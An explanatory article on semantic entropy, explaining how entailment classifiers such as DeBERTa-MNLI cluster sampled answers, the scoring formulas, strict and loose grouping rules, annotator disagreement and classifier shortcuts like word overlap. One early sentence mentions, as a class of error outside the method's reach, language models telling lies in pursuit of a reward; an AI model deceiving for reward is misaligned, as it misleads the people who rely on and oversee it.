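# The reliability of entailment models as judges of meaning in uncertainty estimation

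## How do entailment models decide which answers count as the same?

Uncertainty estimation for language models tries to give each answer a score that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. One large family of methods asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. Two answers can mean the same thing with almost no words in common, so these methods need a way to compare meaning. Since 2023 the usual tool has been an entailment model, a fairly small classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether one follows from the other. Its predictions determine which answers count as the same.

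Repeated sampling can catch only some of what people call hallucinations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this subset *confabulations*, which are wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, even though its instructions are identical. Sampling the same question again will not expose a misconception that the model absorbed in training and repeats every time. They set such errors aside, along with lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning.

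### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. An obvious measure of doubt is then the entropy of the distribution over answers,

$$H = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\ln p(s \mid x),$$

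where $x$ is the question and $s$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the model can produce only one answer, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them. The trouble is that $p(s \mid x)$ belongs to a particular string of words, while the person asking the question cares about what the string means.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the effect of grouping answers by meaning with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, which reflects real uncertainty about the answer. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome" at the same probability, the entropy is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.9. Adding their probabilities before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33, removing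 the 0.61 that came from uncertainty about phrasing.

Length also distorts the entropy, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Long answers therefore have low probabilities and contribute heavily to the entropy, whether or not their content is doubtful. A common remedy, length normalisation, divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has worked in practice but has little theoretical support. It also doesn't solve the Paris problem, because two phrasings of one fact still count as separate outcomes.

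### The entailment task and the usual model

To decide which answers mean the same thing, Kuhn and colleagues borrowed a classifier from an older task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is, *contradiction* means that it is false whenever the premise is true, and *neutral* covers everything else. The standard is looser than in formal logic because it depends on what an ordinary reader would infer.

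Most entailment models in this literature learned the task from MultiNLI (also called MNLI), a dataset introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowdworkers each saw a sentence from an existing text and wrote three new ones: one definitely correct given the original, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This produced about 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The source sentences come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and government documents, but the training portion covers only five. The other five are used to test whether a model can handle kinds of text it was not trained on.

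The labels are human judgments, and people disagree about them. Four more workers relabelled each test and development pair, and the majority label became the official one. Individual labels matched the official label 88.7% of the time, and all five labels agreed for 58.2% of the pairs. One pair in the corpus consists of "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Its official label is neutral, though one annotator understandably chose entailment.

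The usual model is DeBERTa-large with further training on MNLI. DeBERTa belongs to the BERT family of networks, which produce representations of text but do not generate text. Its distinctive feature, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), is that it represents each word with two vectors, one for content and one for position. The model card for Microsoft's *DeBERTa* gives an accuracy on the MNLI development sets of 91.3% for genres that occur in training and 91.1% for those that do not. Both figures are slightly above the rate at which single annotators matched the majority, so there is little room for improvement on this kind of text. Sampled answers from a language model are a different kind of text, so these figures do not show how accurately the model groups them.

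Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both say that DeBERTa-large has 1.5 billion parameters. They seem to have confused it with a larger, 48-layer version, for which *DeBERTa* gives that figure. This doesn't affect their point that a comparison takes little compute relative to generating an answer with a large model.

DeBERTa takes the two texts as a single input, joined by a special separator token, so it can compare words across the texts before it outputs a label. This requires one run of the network for every ordered pair of texts, whereas a method that turned each answer into a vector would need one run per answer.

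### From labels to groups

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "Paris is the capital of France" entails "France has a capital", but the reverse is not true. Kuhn and colleagues therefore count two answers as the same if and only if each entails the other. They judge this in the context of the question, because a short answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own and entails little. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails the full sentence. The procedure therefore puts the question before each answer when comparing them.

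The whole algorithm, which goes by the name of bidirectional entailment clustering (entailment clustering for short), is brief:

1. Sample a number of answers to the question, with enough randomness that they can differ. Both papers settle on ten.
2. Let the first answer form a group of its own.
3. Take the next answer. Join the question and the first member of an existing group, then the separator, then the question and the new answer, and run the entailment model on the result. Swap the two halves and run it again.
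4. If the label is entailment both times, put the new answer into that group. Otherwise try the next group.
5. If no group accepts the answer, start a new group with it. Return to step 3 until no answers remain.

Comparing a pair of answers takes two runs of the classifier. If ten answers all agree, the method compares each of the last nine only with the first, which takes 18 runs. If all ten differ, it compares all 45 pairs, which takes 90 runs. Agreement reduces the number of runs because the method compares a new answer with only one member of each group. This is safe if sameness is transitive, so that an answer matching the first member also matches the rest. A classifier's predictions may not be transitive, even though true synonymy is.

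The rule favors separating answers over joining them. Two answers join only if the classifier outputs entailment in both directions, so a single "neutral" keeps them apart. The grouping can go wrong in two ways. A false split puts answers with the same meaning in different groups, which raises the entropy, while a false merge puts answers with different meanings in the same group, which lowers it.

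### From groups to a score

Once the groups exist, the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution over groups $c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

This formula gave 0.33 for Paris and London. Nobody can list every meaning a model might express, so the sum has to be estimated from the sample, and the two founding papers print different estimators. Farquhar and colleagues add up the probabilities within each sampled group, rescale them so that the groups sum to one, and apply the formula above. The rescaling is needed because length-normalised probabilities can otherwise add up to more than one. Kuhn and colleagues take the plain average of $-\log p(C_i \mid x)$ over the groups. Applied literally to the Paris example,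 their estimator gives 1.20, because it gives the unlikely London group the same weight as the likely Paris one. So two papers that both report "semantic entropy" may be reporting different quantities.

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities at all. For them Farquhar and colleagues introduced *discrete semantic entropy*, which replaces the probability of a group with its share of the $M$ samples:

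$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{i} \frac{|C_i|}{M} \log \frac{|C_i|}{M}.$$

If seven of ten answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, the score is 0.80. The highest possible score with ten samples is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, which occurs when every answer is in its own group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete form performs about as well as the original. The discrete form depends more completely on the entailment model, however, because group sizes are its only input. An answer in a group of its own counts for a tenth of the samples, no matter how improbable its wording was.

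### What the early results showed

Researchers test an uncertainty score by checking how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't affect the AUROC.

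Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an openly available language model, using versions with up to 30 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model has a passage to consult. Length-normalised entropy without grouping scored 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping gave a small gain. The number of groups also differed between right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the model's ten answers to a question fell into 1.89 groups on average when it got the question right and 3.89 when it got it wrong. Counting the groups, without using probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.27 and 1.77, and the count alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

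Farquhar and colleagues, whose paper made the method widely known, reported a larger gain. They ran six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic word problems. Over the 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for naive entropy, the version without grouping. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, with some worked examples in the prompt, gave 0.698. A supervised classifier on the model's internal states gave 0.687. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

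Neither paper isolates why the gap over ungrouped entropy grew from two or three points to ten. Longer answers are probably part of the reason. TriviaQA answers are mostly single words or short phrases, whereas the later experiments asked for complete sentences, averaging 96 characters, and there are far more ways to word the same meaning in a sentence. But the models, datasets and sampling temperature also changed. The six models date from 2023, so their scores are now a poor guide to current systems.

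The labels in this experiment matter for judging entailment models by it. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide which answers were wrong by comparing each with a reference answer, and the wrong answers include consistent mistakes that no sampling method could detect. They therefore regard the figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations.

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers with GPT-3.5 rather than DeBERTa, after comparing several options. They prompted it with the question and two answers and asked for one of the three NLI labels. This made it an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether answers agree. The 0.790 result therefore supports two-way entailment as a grouping procedure, but is not direct evidence about the small classifier that most later work uses for it. Farquhar and colleagues did use DeBERTa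 in a further experiment on biographies, where the comparisons were between short claims and short answers, and it gave a better AUROC on the training data than the alternatives. Because DeBERTa recognised fewer of the true matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, they loosened the rule to require entailment in only one direction, provided that neither direction was labelled a contradiction.

### Comparison and scoring

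*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes semantic entropy and the many related methods with one formula, $U = F(S)$. A *comparison step* takes each pair of the $N$ sampled answers, together with the question, and records in an $N \times N$ matrix $S$ how far the two agree. A *scoring step* $F$ turns the matrix into a number $U$. In semantic entropy, the matrix holds only ones and zeros, and the scoring step uses them to identify the groups of answers and compute their entropy. Kernel language entropy, a later method, keeps the entailment model's probabilities as graded similarities and applies a version of entropy that works on matrices. Other scores count the groups or use the eigenvalues of the matrix.

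The entailment model deserves separate attention because every scoring step depends on the answers only through the matrix $S$. Some scores may reduce the effect of an error in $S$, but none can use the original text to correct it, for example when two answers named the same city but were judged different. Hoche and colleagues complain that researchers have devoted nearly all their creative effort to $F$ while using existing tools for the comparison. Experiments with alternative tools are needed to determine whether improving the comparison step is worth the effort.

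Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give a similar account in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* They treat the comparison between outputs as a "semantic relation" $R$, which an entailment model, an LLM judge or an embedding model (one that turns each text into a vector) can supply. They note that a reading of uncertainty over meanings is "only as faithful as the implementation of $R$". The survey calls semantic entropy the foundational work among clustering methods and lists several later methods that keep its groups but change something else. For example, one corrects the bias from seeing only a few samples, and another steers the model towards more varied answers before grouping. An earlier survey, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), counts semantic clustering as one of four main approaches. The others use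 the confidence a model states in words, token probabilities and hidden states, or the average similarity of the answers.

Recent experiments also still use the original method, often with the same DeBERTa checkpoint. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies signals for passing queries from one model to another, groups answers this way and divides the discrete entropy by $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of samples, so that scores from different sample sizes share a scale from 0 to 1. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) pools the answers to several clarified versions of a question and groups them all in one pass. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) includes semantic entropy among the baselines for its new method. Even *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which clusters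 vectors instead of using the classifier, describes its approach in relation to it, as "DeBERTa-free".

A handful of papers is no census, but it does show that "entailment clustering" covers a range of settings.

| Work | Model for the comparison | Condition for sharing a group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | DeBERTa-large, MNLI | Entailment is the predicted label in both directions | Entropy from token probabilities |
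| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length answers | GPT-3.5 with a prompt | Entailment in both directions | Entropy from token probabilities, and the discrete form |
| Farquhar and colleagues, biographies | DeBERTa-large, MNLI | Entailment in at least one direction, contradiction in neither | Discrete form |
| *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* | DeBERTa-large, MNLI | Probability of entailment above 0.5 in both directions | Discrete form divided by $\log k$ |
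| *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* | DeBERTa-large, MNLI | Entailment in both directions with the group's representative | Average of $-\log$ group probability over the sampled answers |

A threshold of 0.5 is only slightly stricter than taking the most probable of three labels, because a label can be the most probable at 0.45. Other differences could matter more. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens in total in some runs, so the classifier doesn't receive any text beyond that limit. The relaxed rule for biographies accepts a pair such as "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998", because the second date entails the first. The strict rule in the other four rows would separate them, because the first doesn't entail the second.

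## Is mutual entailment the same as sameness of meaning?

Even a classifier that never misjudged entailment could group answers wrongly if the method's definition of sameness of meaning were wrong. Under that definition, two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other. The argument for this definition is that if answer A entails answer B, then B is true whenever A is true. If B also entails A, the two are true in exactly the same situations, so one can't be right while the other is wrong. Variation between them therefore can't be a sign of factual error.

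Mutual entailment also has the formal properties needed to divide any set of answers into groups that don't overlap. Every statement entails itself, the order of the two statements doesn't matter, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

Under formal logic, defining sameness of meaning as mutual entailment would group together answers that mean different things. The statement "7 + 5 = 13" is true in no situation, so it entails everything, including "7 + 5 = 14", which entails it in turn. By that standard, all the wrong answers to a sum would mean the same. The method avoids this problem only because entailment models follow the looser standard of what an ordinary reader would infer. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that two answers mean the same "if and only if" they entail each other. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues wrote "only if" and acknowledged that mutual entailment does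 not always guarantee the same meaning.

### What people call a paraphrase

Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch (2019), in *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations*, tested the definition against human judgment. Ten crowdworkers judged each of 520 pairs of sentences about education, technology and language. One task asked whether the two sentences had approximately the same meaning. Another asked, for each pair in both orders, whether the first sentence made the second true. The researchers ran the tasks separately so that answers to one would not influence the other. They counted a relation as present if at least six of the ten workers saw it.

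Among the 160 pairs that people called paraphrases, entailment ran in both directions for 64%, in only one direction for 28% and in neither for 8%. Of the pairs with mutual entailment, 94% were paraphrases. Mutual entailment was therefore good evidence of shared meaning, but its absence was poor evidence of a difference in meaning.

In one exception, workers judged that "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" and "The Bible is written in Latin" each make the other true, but not that they mean the same. In another, they called "Girls get a good school education everywhere" a paraphrase of a sentence saying that girls all over the world have a higher chance of a good school education, although a higher chance doesn't guarantee one. The word "approximately" in the instructions surely explains part of the gap, and these sentences are not answers to questions. Still, a person comparing two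 sampled answers would probably apply a similarly relaxed standard.

### Fragments

Placing the question before each answer lets a reader turn a fragment such as "Paris" into a full statement. It also creates conflicts between answers that otherwise would not conflict, such as "Paris" and "Rome" when both are given as the capital of the same country.

Even with the prefix, the classifier receives a question and a word instead of the claim that the entailment task requires, so it has to combine the two itself. The prompt that Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 is more explicit because it introduces the texts as possible answers to the question.

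The question itself also lacks some context. "Where did she go next?" makes sense only to someone who has followed the conversation. Names raise the same problem. Kuhn and colleagues give "Thomas Edison." and "Edison." as an example of two answers with the same meaning, and their method assigned the pair a low semantic entropy of 0.10, compared with 0.87 for "Thomas." and "George." But many people are called Edison, so the two answers entail each other only for a reader who knows which Edison the question could be about.

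### How much detail counts?

Farquhar and colleagues report a failure that a better classifier would not have prevented. The question was "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?", about a British satellite broadcaster. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives the year 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, whereas entropy without grouping did not. Discrete semantic entropy for the three printed answers is 0.64, and it would be zero if they shared a group.

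The reference answer gave only the year, and Farquhar and colleagues call the difference between the day and the year "probably irrelevant" here. They add that the separation would have been right in some contexts. Someone checking a contract might need the day, whereas someone writing a short company history might not. Both could ask the question in the same words, because "when" does not specify a level of detail.

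In another of their examples, the model was asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants, and it answered "industrial" in some samples and "heavy industrial" in another. This time the method counted the answers as one meaning, which Farquhar and colleagues present as a success. Yet "heavy industrial" is more specific than "industrial", just as a full date is more specific than a year, so a strictly accurate classifier would have separated them. Kuhn and colleagues had already described their own implementation as slightly "soft" because it sometimes joins answers that are not quite equivalent, and this softness helps in cases like this one.

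Joining and separating are not the only options. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, keep a record of which groups entail which others. Their example is a question about whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was written for. The sampled answers include "queen elizabeth ii" and the vaguer "queen elizabeth", each with probability 0.1. "George VI", in two spellings, has 0.5 in total, and "edward viii" has 0.1. After rescaling, semantic entropy is 1.07 if the two queens are separate and 0.90 if they are together. (The paper prints 2, which is the value in bits when the two spellings of George VI also count as separate answers.)

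Their method treats each group as a set of possible meanings. "Queen elizabeth" covers Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth, so half of its probability goes to each possibility. This seems a sensible way to treat a vague answer. George VI's wife, crowned with him in 1937, was also Queen Elizabeth, though many readers would assume that both answers refer to Elizabeth II. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that the method detects errors better than seven other methods on short answers. But it also reserves probability for answers that never appeared in the sample, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the treatment of vague answers contributed.

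### Added remarks

Models often include details that weren't requested. For example, three answers to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" might be "Shakespeare", "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford" and "Shakespeare, who was born in London". Each longer answer entails the short one, but the short one entails neither of them. The strict rule requires entailment in both directions, so it puts the first two answers in separate groups, although they name the same author and are both true.

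It also separates the answer with the false birthplace from the short one. That could be useful, since the reader will see the whole sentence and may believe it. But the higher entropy doesn't show whether the birthplace is correct, because adding the true one would raise the entropy just as much.

Entailment judgments can also depend on background knowledge. A reader who knows where Shakespeare was born might say that the Stratford remark follows from the short answer and that the London remark contradicts it. The standard of what an ordinary reader would infer doesn't specify how much general knowledge that reader may use, so two careful annotators could label these pairs differently without either misreading them.

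### Strict and loose rules

Researchers have relaxed the condition for putting two answers in the same group to allow for differences in detail and added remarks. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, call the original condition "strict entailment". Farquhar and colleagues call their looser rule for biographies "non-defeating". Under this rule, one of the two labels can be neutral but not both, and neither can be a contradiction.

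*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) groups two answers if their labels contain no contradiction, or if they include "at least one entailment label in both directions". Read literally, the first condition groups answers that are neutral in both directions.

A perfect classifier could produce only four combinations of labels for answers that might be true, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A. The three rules treat them as follows.

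| Labels in the two directions | Example | Strict | Non-defeating | Cao and colleagues, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | "Paris" and "It's Paris" | Together | Together | Together |
| Entailment, neutral | "1 October 1998" and "1998" | Apart | Together | Together |
| Neutral, neutral | Two different functions of one protein | Apart | Apart | Together |
| Contradiction, contradiction | "Paris" and "Rome" as the capital of France | Apart | Apart | Apart |

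The protein example in the third row comes from Farquhar and colleagues. When they asked their model what the protein STARD10 does, it said in different answers that the protein regulates the cell's skeleton, genetic recombination or fat metabolism. They count this as a confabulation that semantic entropy correctly detected. But a protein can have several functions, so the answers don't contradict one another. A rule that joins neutral pairs could put all three in one group, which would count as complete agreement.

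Cao and colleagues use their groups differently, which makes their rule more reasonable. They turn the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Two compatible options would split that probability, so the options mainly need to exclude each other. Using the raw answers as options instead lowered the AUROC by 0.016 to 0.066 on TriviaQA across seven models, and by 0.055 to 0.111 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. This is good evidence for grouping, but the experiment did not compare their rule with the strict one.

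The figures from Gold and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two rules. If a classifier reproduced their majority labels exactly, the strict rule would join 64% of the paraphrases, and 94% of the pairs it joined would be paraphrases. The non-defeating rule would join 92% of the paraphrases, but only about 75% of the pairs it joined would be paraphrases, because people saw the same meaning in 52% of the pairs with one-way entailment. The strict rule produces many false splits, and the non-defeating rule replaces most of them with false merges. Which rule is better depends on how often a model's answers differ in detail and how often they differ in substance.

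Unlike mutual entailment, the looser rule is not transitive. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but the two full dates contradict each other. The groups can therefore depend on which answer comes first, even if every label is correct.

### How far people agree about entailment

We have so far assumed that each pair has a correct label, but the annotators of MultiNLI often disagreed. Gold and colleagues collected ten judgments per pair, which show disagreement in more detail. On average, 83% of workers agreed with the majority about entailment, and 75% did when the majority said that entailment was present. Among pairs for which at least half of the workers saw entailment, all ten saw it in only 10%, and just five or six saw it in 36%.

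People agreed more about sameness of meaning than about entailment, and they matched the majority answer 87% of the time for paraphrase. On control pairs, whose answers the researchers had set in advance, workers gave the expected answer 98% of the time for paraphrase and 89% for entailment. This counts against the usual procedure, which replaces the paraphrase question with two entailment questions that people answer less consistently, and requires a yes to both.

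Much of the trouble may lie in the neutral label. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) describes it as a mixture of logically different cases: unrelated sentences, inferences that fail for reasons of usage rather than meaning, and hypotheses that are more specific than the premise. The paper also cites earlier findings that annotators agree substantially less on neutral pairs than on pairs with the other two labels. This mixture is a problem for grouping answers because going from "1998" to "1 October 1998" gets the same label as going from one function of a protein to another, although only the dates might belong together.

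A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If 60% of all possible annotators would see entailment in a pair, a new panel of ten would still give it fewer than six votes 37% of the time. An error rate that treats such labels as the truth therefore counts as wrong some reasonable answers that a large minority of annotators would give. The problem is probably smaller for short factual answers than for general sentences about education, since few people would hesitate over "Paris" and "Rome". It is likely to be worst for the differences in detail and emphasis on which the strict and loose rules give different results.

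### Sameness with respect to the question

A defender of the method can reply that a question-answering system doesn't need a general theory of meaning. It only needs to know whether two texts give the same answer to the question at hand. If $a_q(s)$ stands for the part of text $s$ that answers question $q$, the condition becomes

$$s \sim_q s' \iff a_q(s) = a_q(s').$$

Because this is an equality, it divides answers into non-overlapping groups, which the non-defeating rule can't guarantee. It completes fragments and ignores extra details such as Shakespeare's birthplace. If the question is "In which year did the service launch?", it groups "1 October 1998" with "3 March 1998" because both give 1998. Both entailment rules would keep these dates apart, since the full answers contradict each other. Prefixing the question to each answer would not change this, because it fills in missing context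 but does not remove extra detail.

Farquhar and colleagues already use a criterion of this kind when they check answers against the reference. They ask GPT-4 whether the two mean the same "within the context of the question", not whether either entails the other. GPT-4 can therefore accept "1 October 1998" as equivalent to a reference that gives only the year, while the same difference counts as a sign of uncertainty in another part of the experiment.

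The reply is right about what such a system needs, but it leaves two difficulties. First, some questions do not determine $a_q$. "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" does not specify how precise the date should be, and a question with several correct answers does not specify whether two of them should count as the same answer. Second, a score that ignores added remarks covers only part of what the reader sees and gives no warning when those remarks are false.

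One way around the second difficulty is to write a separate question for each claim. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a language model write questions that each claim might answer, and asked for the shortest possible answers. Short answers leave little room for additions, but the comparison then depends on whether the questions are about the right thing. Farquhar and colleagues found that sometimes they were not, and identify the difficulty of writing the questions as the procedure's main source of error.

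## What shortcuts do entailment models learn from their training data?

A trained classifier has to apply whatever definition of sameness a method adopts, and classifiers learn any pattern that separates the labels in their training data. Some of these patterns have nothing to do with entailment and come from the way people wrote the data. MultiNLI followed the method of an earlier dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. For both datasets, crowdworkers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

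Workers who write many sentences for these datasets fall into habits. For the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field", SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one, which might be true. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed sentences, and neutral sentences often state a purpose, as "to catch a stick" does. To write a contradiction, workers often just added "no", "never" or "nobody". Researchers use the term *annotation artifacts* for such patterns, which predict the label but are not the reason for it.

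### Guessing the label without the premise

Entailment is a relation between two texts, so one of them alone should reveal little about the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training fastText, a classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses only. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% in the genres that occur in training and 52.3% in the others. Always choosing the most common label would give 34% to 35%.

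In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains over that baseline were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which crowd workers were asked to write hypotheses. Artifacts can also arise without crowd-writing. On one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, the network reached 86.6% without the premise, which was better than the best published result with it (80.6%).

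These experiments show that the data contain clues to the label, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three models that used both sentences scored 87.6% on MultiNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Shortcuts don't explain the whole gap, because some easy pairs test a genuine inference that happens to involve a telltale word, such as inferring "animal" from "dog".

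When a method compares two sampled answers, it runs the classifier twice so that each answer serves as the hypothesis once. It groups the answers only if both runs output entailment. A word associated with neutral or contradiction can therefore keep them apart even if only one answer contains it, while a word associated with entailment would have to influence both runs to join them. Cues in the hypothesis should thus cause mostly false splits. Yes/no questions are a good test case because "yes" is one of the most typical words of entailed sentences in MultiNLI and "no" is a strong sign of contradiction. A classifier that relied on these cues would separate "No" from "No, it isn't" more often than "Yes" from "Yes, it is", which would make the language model seem less certain of its negative answers than of its positive ones.

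The question prefix could make this worse, since it is part of the hypothesis in every comparison. If the question is "Which of these countries has never won the tournament?", the word "never" could lead the model to judge that all the answers differ in meaning. Both predictions are inferences from experiments on written sentence pairs, and neither 2018 study used sampled answers.

### Word overlap

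McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a shortcut that does use the premise. A classifier could assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words. They also studied two narrower versions of the shortcut. One accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, so it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it would wrongly conclude that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

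Training on MultiNLI encourages the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such pairs labeled entailment in the training set and only 261 with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can handle these 133 pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

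McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to check whether models had learned the shortcut. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, the strongest at the time. All four were almost always right when the correct label was entailment. When it was not, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when the subject and object had swapped places. People also find the sentences harder than MultiNLI's, but crowdworkers scored 76% and did about equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

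The question prefix makes overlap a concern for sampled answers, because it gives every pair a block of shared words. Suppose we measure overlap as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. "Paris" and "Rome" have an overlap of zero. With "What is the capital of France?" in front of each, they share six words out of eight, which gives 0.75. If we replace "Rome" with "That would be the city of Paris", the overlap with "Paris" is seven out of eleven, or 0.64. A classifier that went by overlap alone would rate the two different cities as more alike than the two answers that agree. This predicts false merges of answers that differ in one name.

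However, HANS doesn't test quite this situation, because its pairs have *every* word of the hypothesis in the premise, and "Rome" does not occur in the text that ends with "Paris". Its results apply directly only to a smaller set of answers, such as those to "Which is larger, Jupiter or Saturn?" The prefix already contains both names, so a model that treats complete word overlap as entailment would group "Jupiter" with "Saturn". It would also group "Germany beat Argentina" with "Argentina beat Germany". Checking entailment in both directions doesn't prevent this, because the words match in both.

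The shortcut would affect "Paris" and "Rome" only if more overlap made entailment more likely. A classifier could learn this from *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, where the average overlap is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral pairs, even after filtering to reduce such differences. A rule that predicts the label from overlap alone scores 54.09% on the normal version and 39.66% on a harder selection. But because contradictions overlap more than neutral pairs there, a classifier could also learn that one changed word in an otherwise matching sentence means contradiction, which would correctly separate Paris from Rome. Kuhn and colleagues reported high entropy for "Thomas." and "George.", which suggests that DeBERTa treated the two names as different in meaning.

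*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models use overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns and kept ten that were statistically associated with a label in MultiNLI. Another model then removed each pattern from sentence pairs, with edits meant to preserve the correct label. They counted a classifier as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative, used six. Both models used all three overlap patterns. In an audit of 100 edited pairs, 94 still had their original label.

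Hoche and colleagues ran the closest test on answers to questions, rewriting correct answers so that only the key fact changed. In their main results, they report that sentence embeddings gave these pairs a similarity of 0.91, which is far too high, but they give no figure for entailment models. The claim that entailment models wrongly merge "Paris" and "Rome" is therefore still an inference, and a weaker one than the same claim about "Jupiter" and "Saturn".

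### Negation, numbers and names

Ravuru and Srivastava's results also show that a cue in the data doesn't guarantee an error in the model. In their sample, the word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. The pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis has an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. RoBERTa also didn't rely on three contradiction cues that BERT used. DeBERTa is newer than both, so it may be less sensitive to negation words than the oldest experiments suggest.

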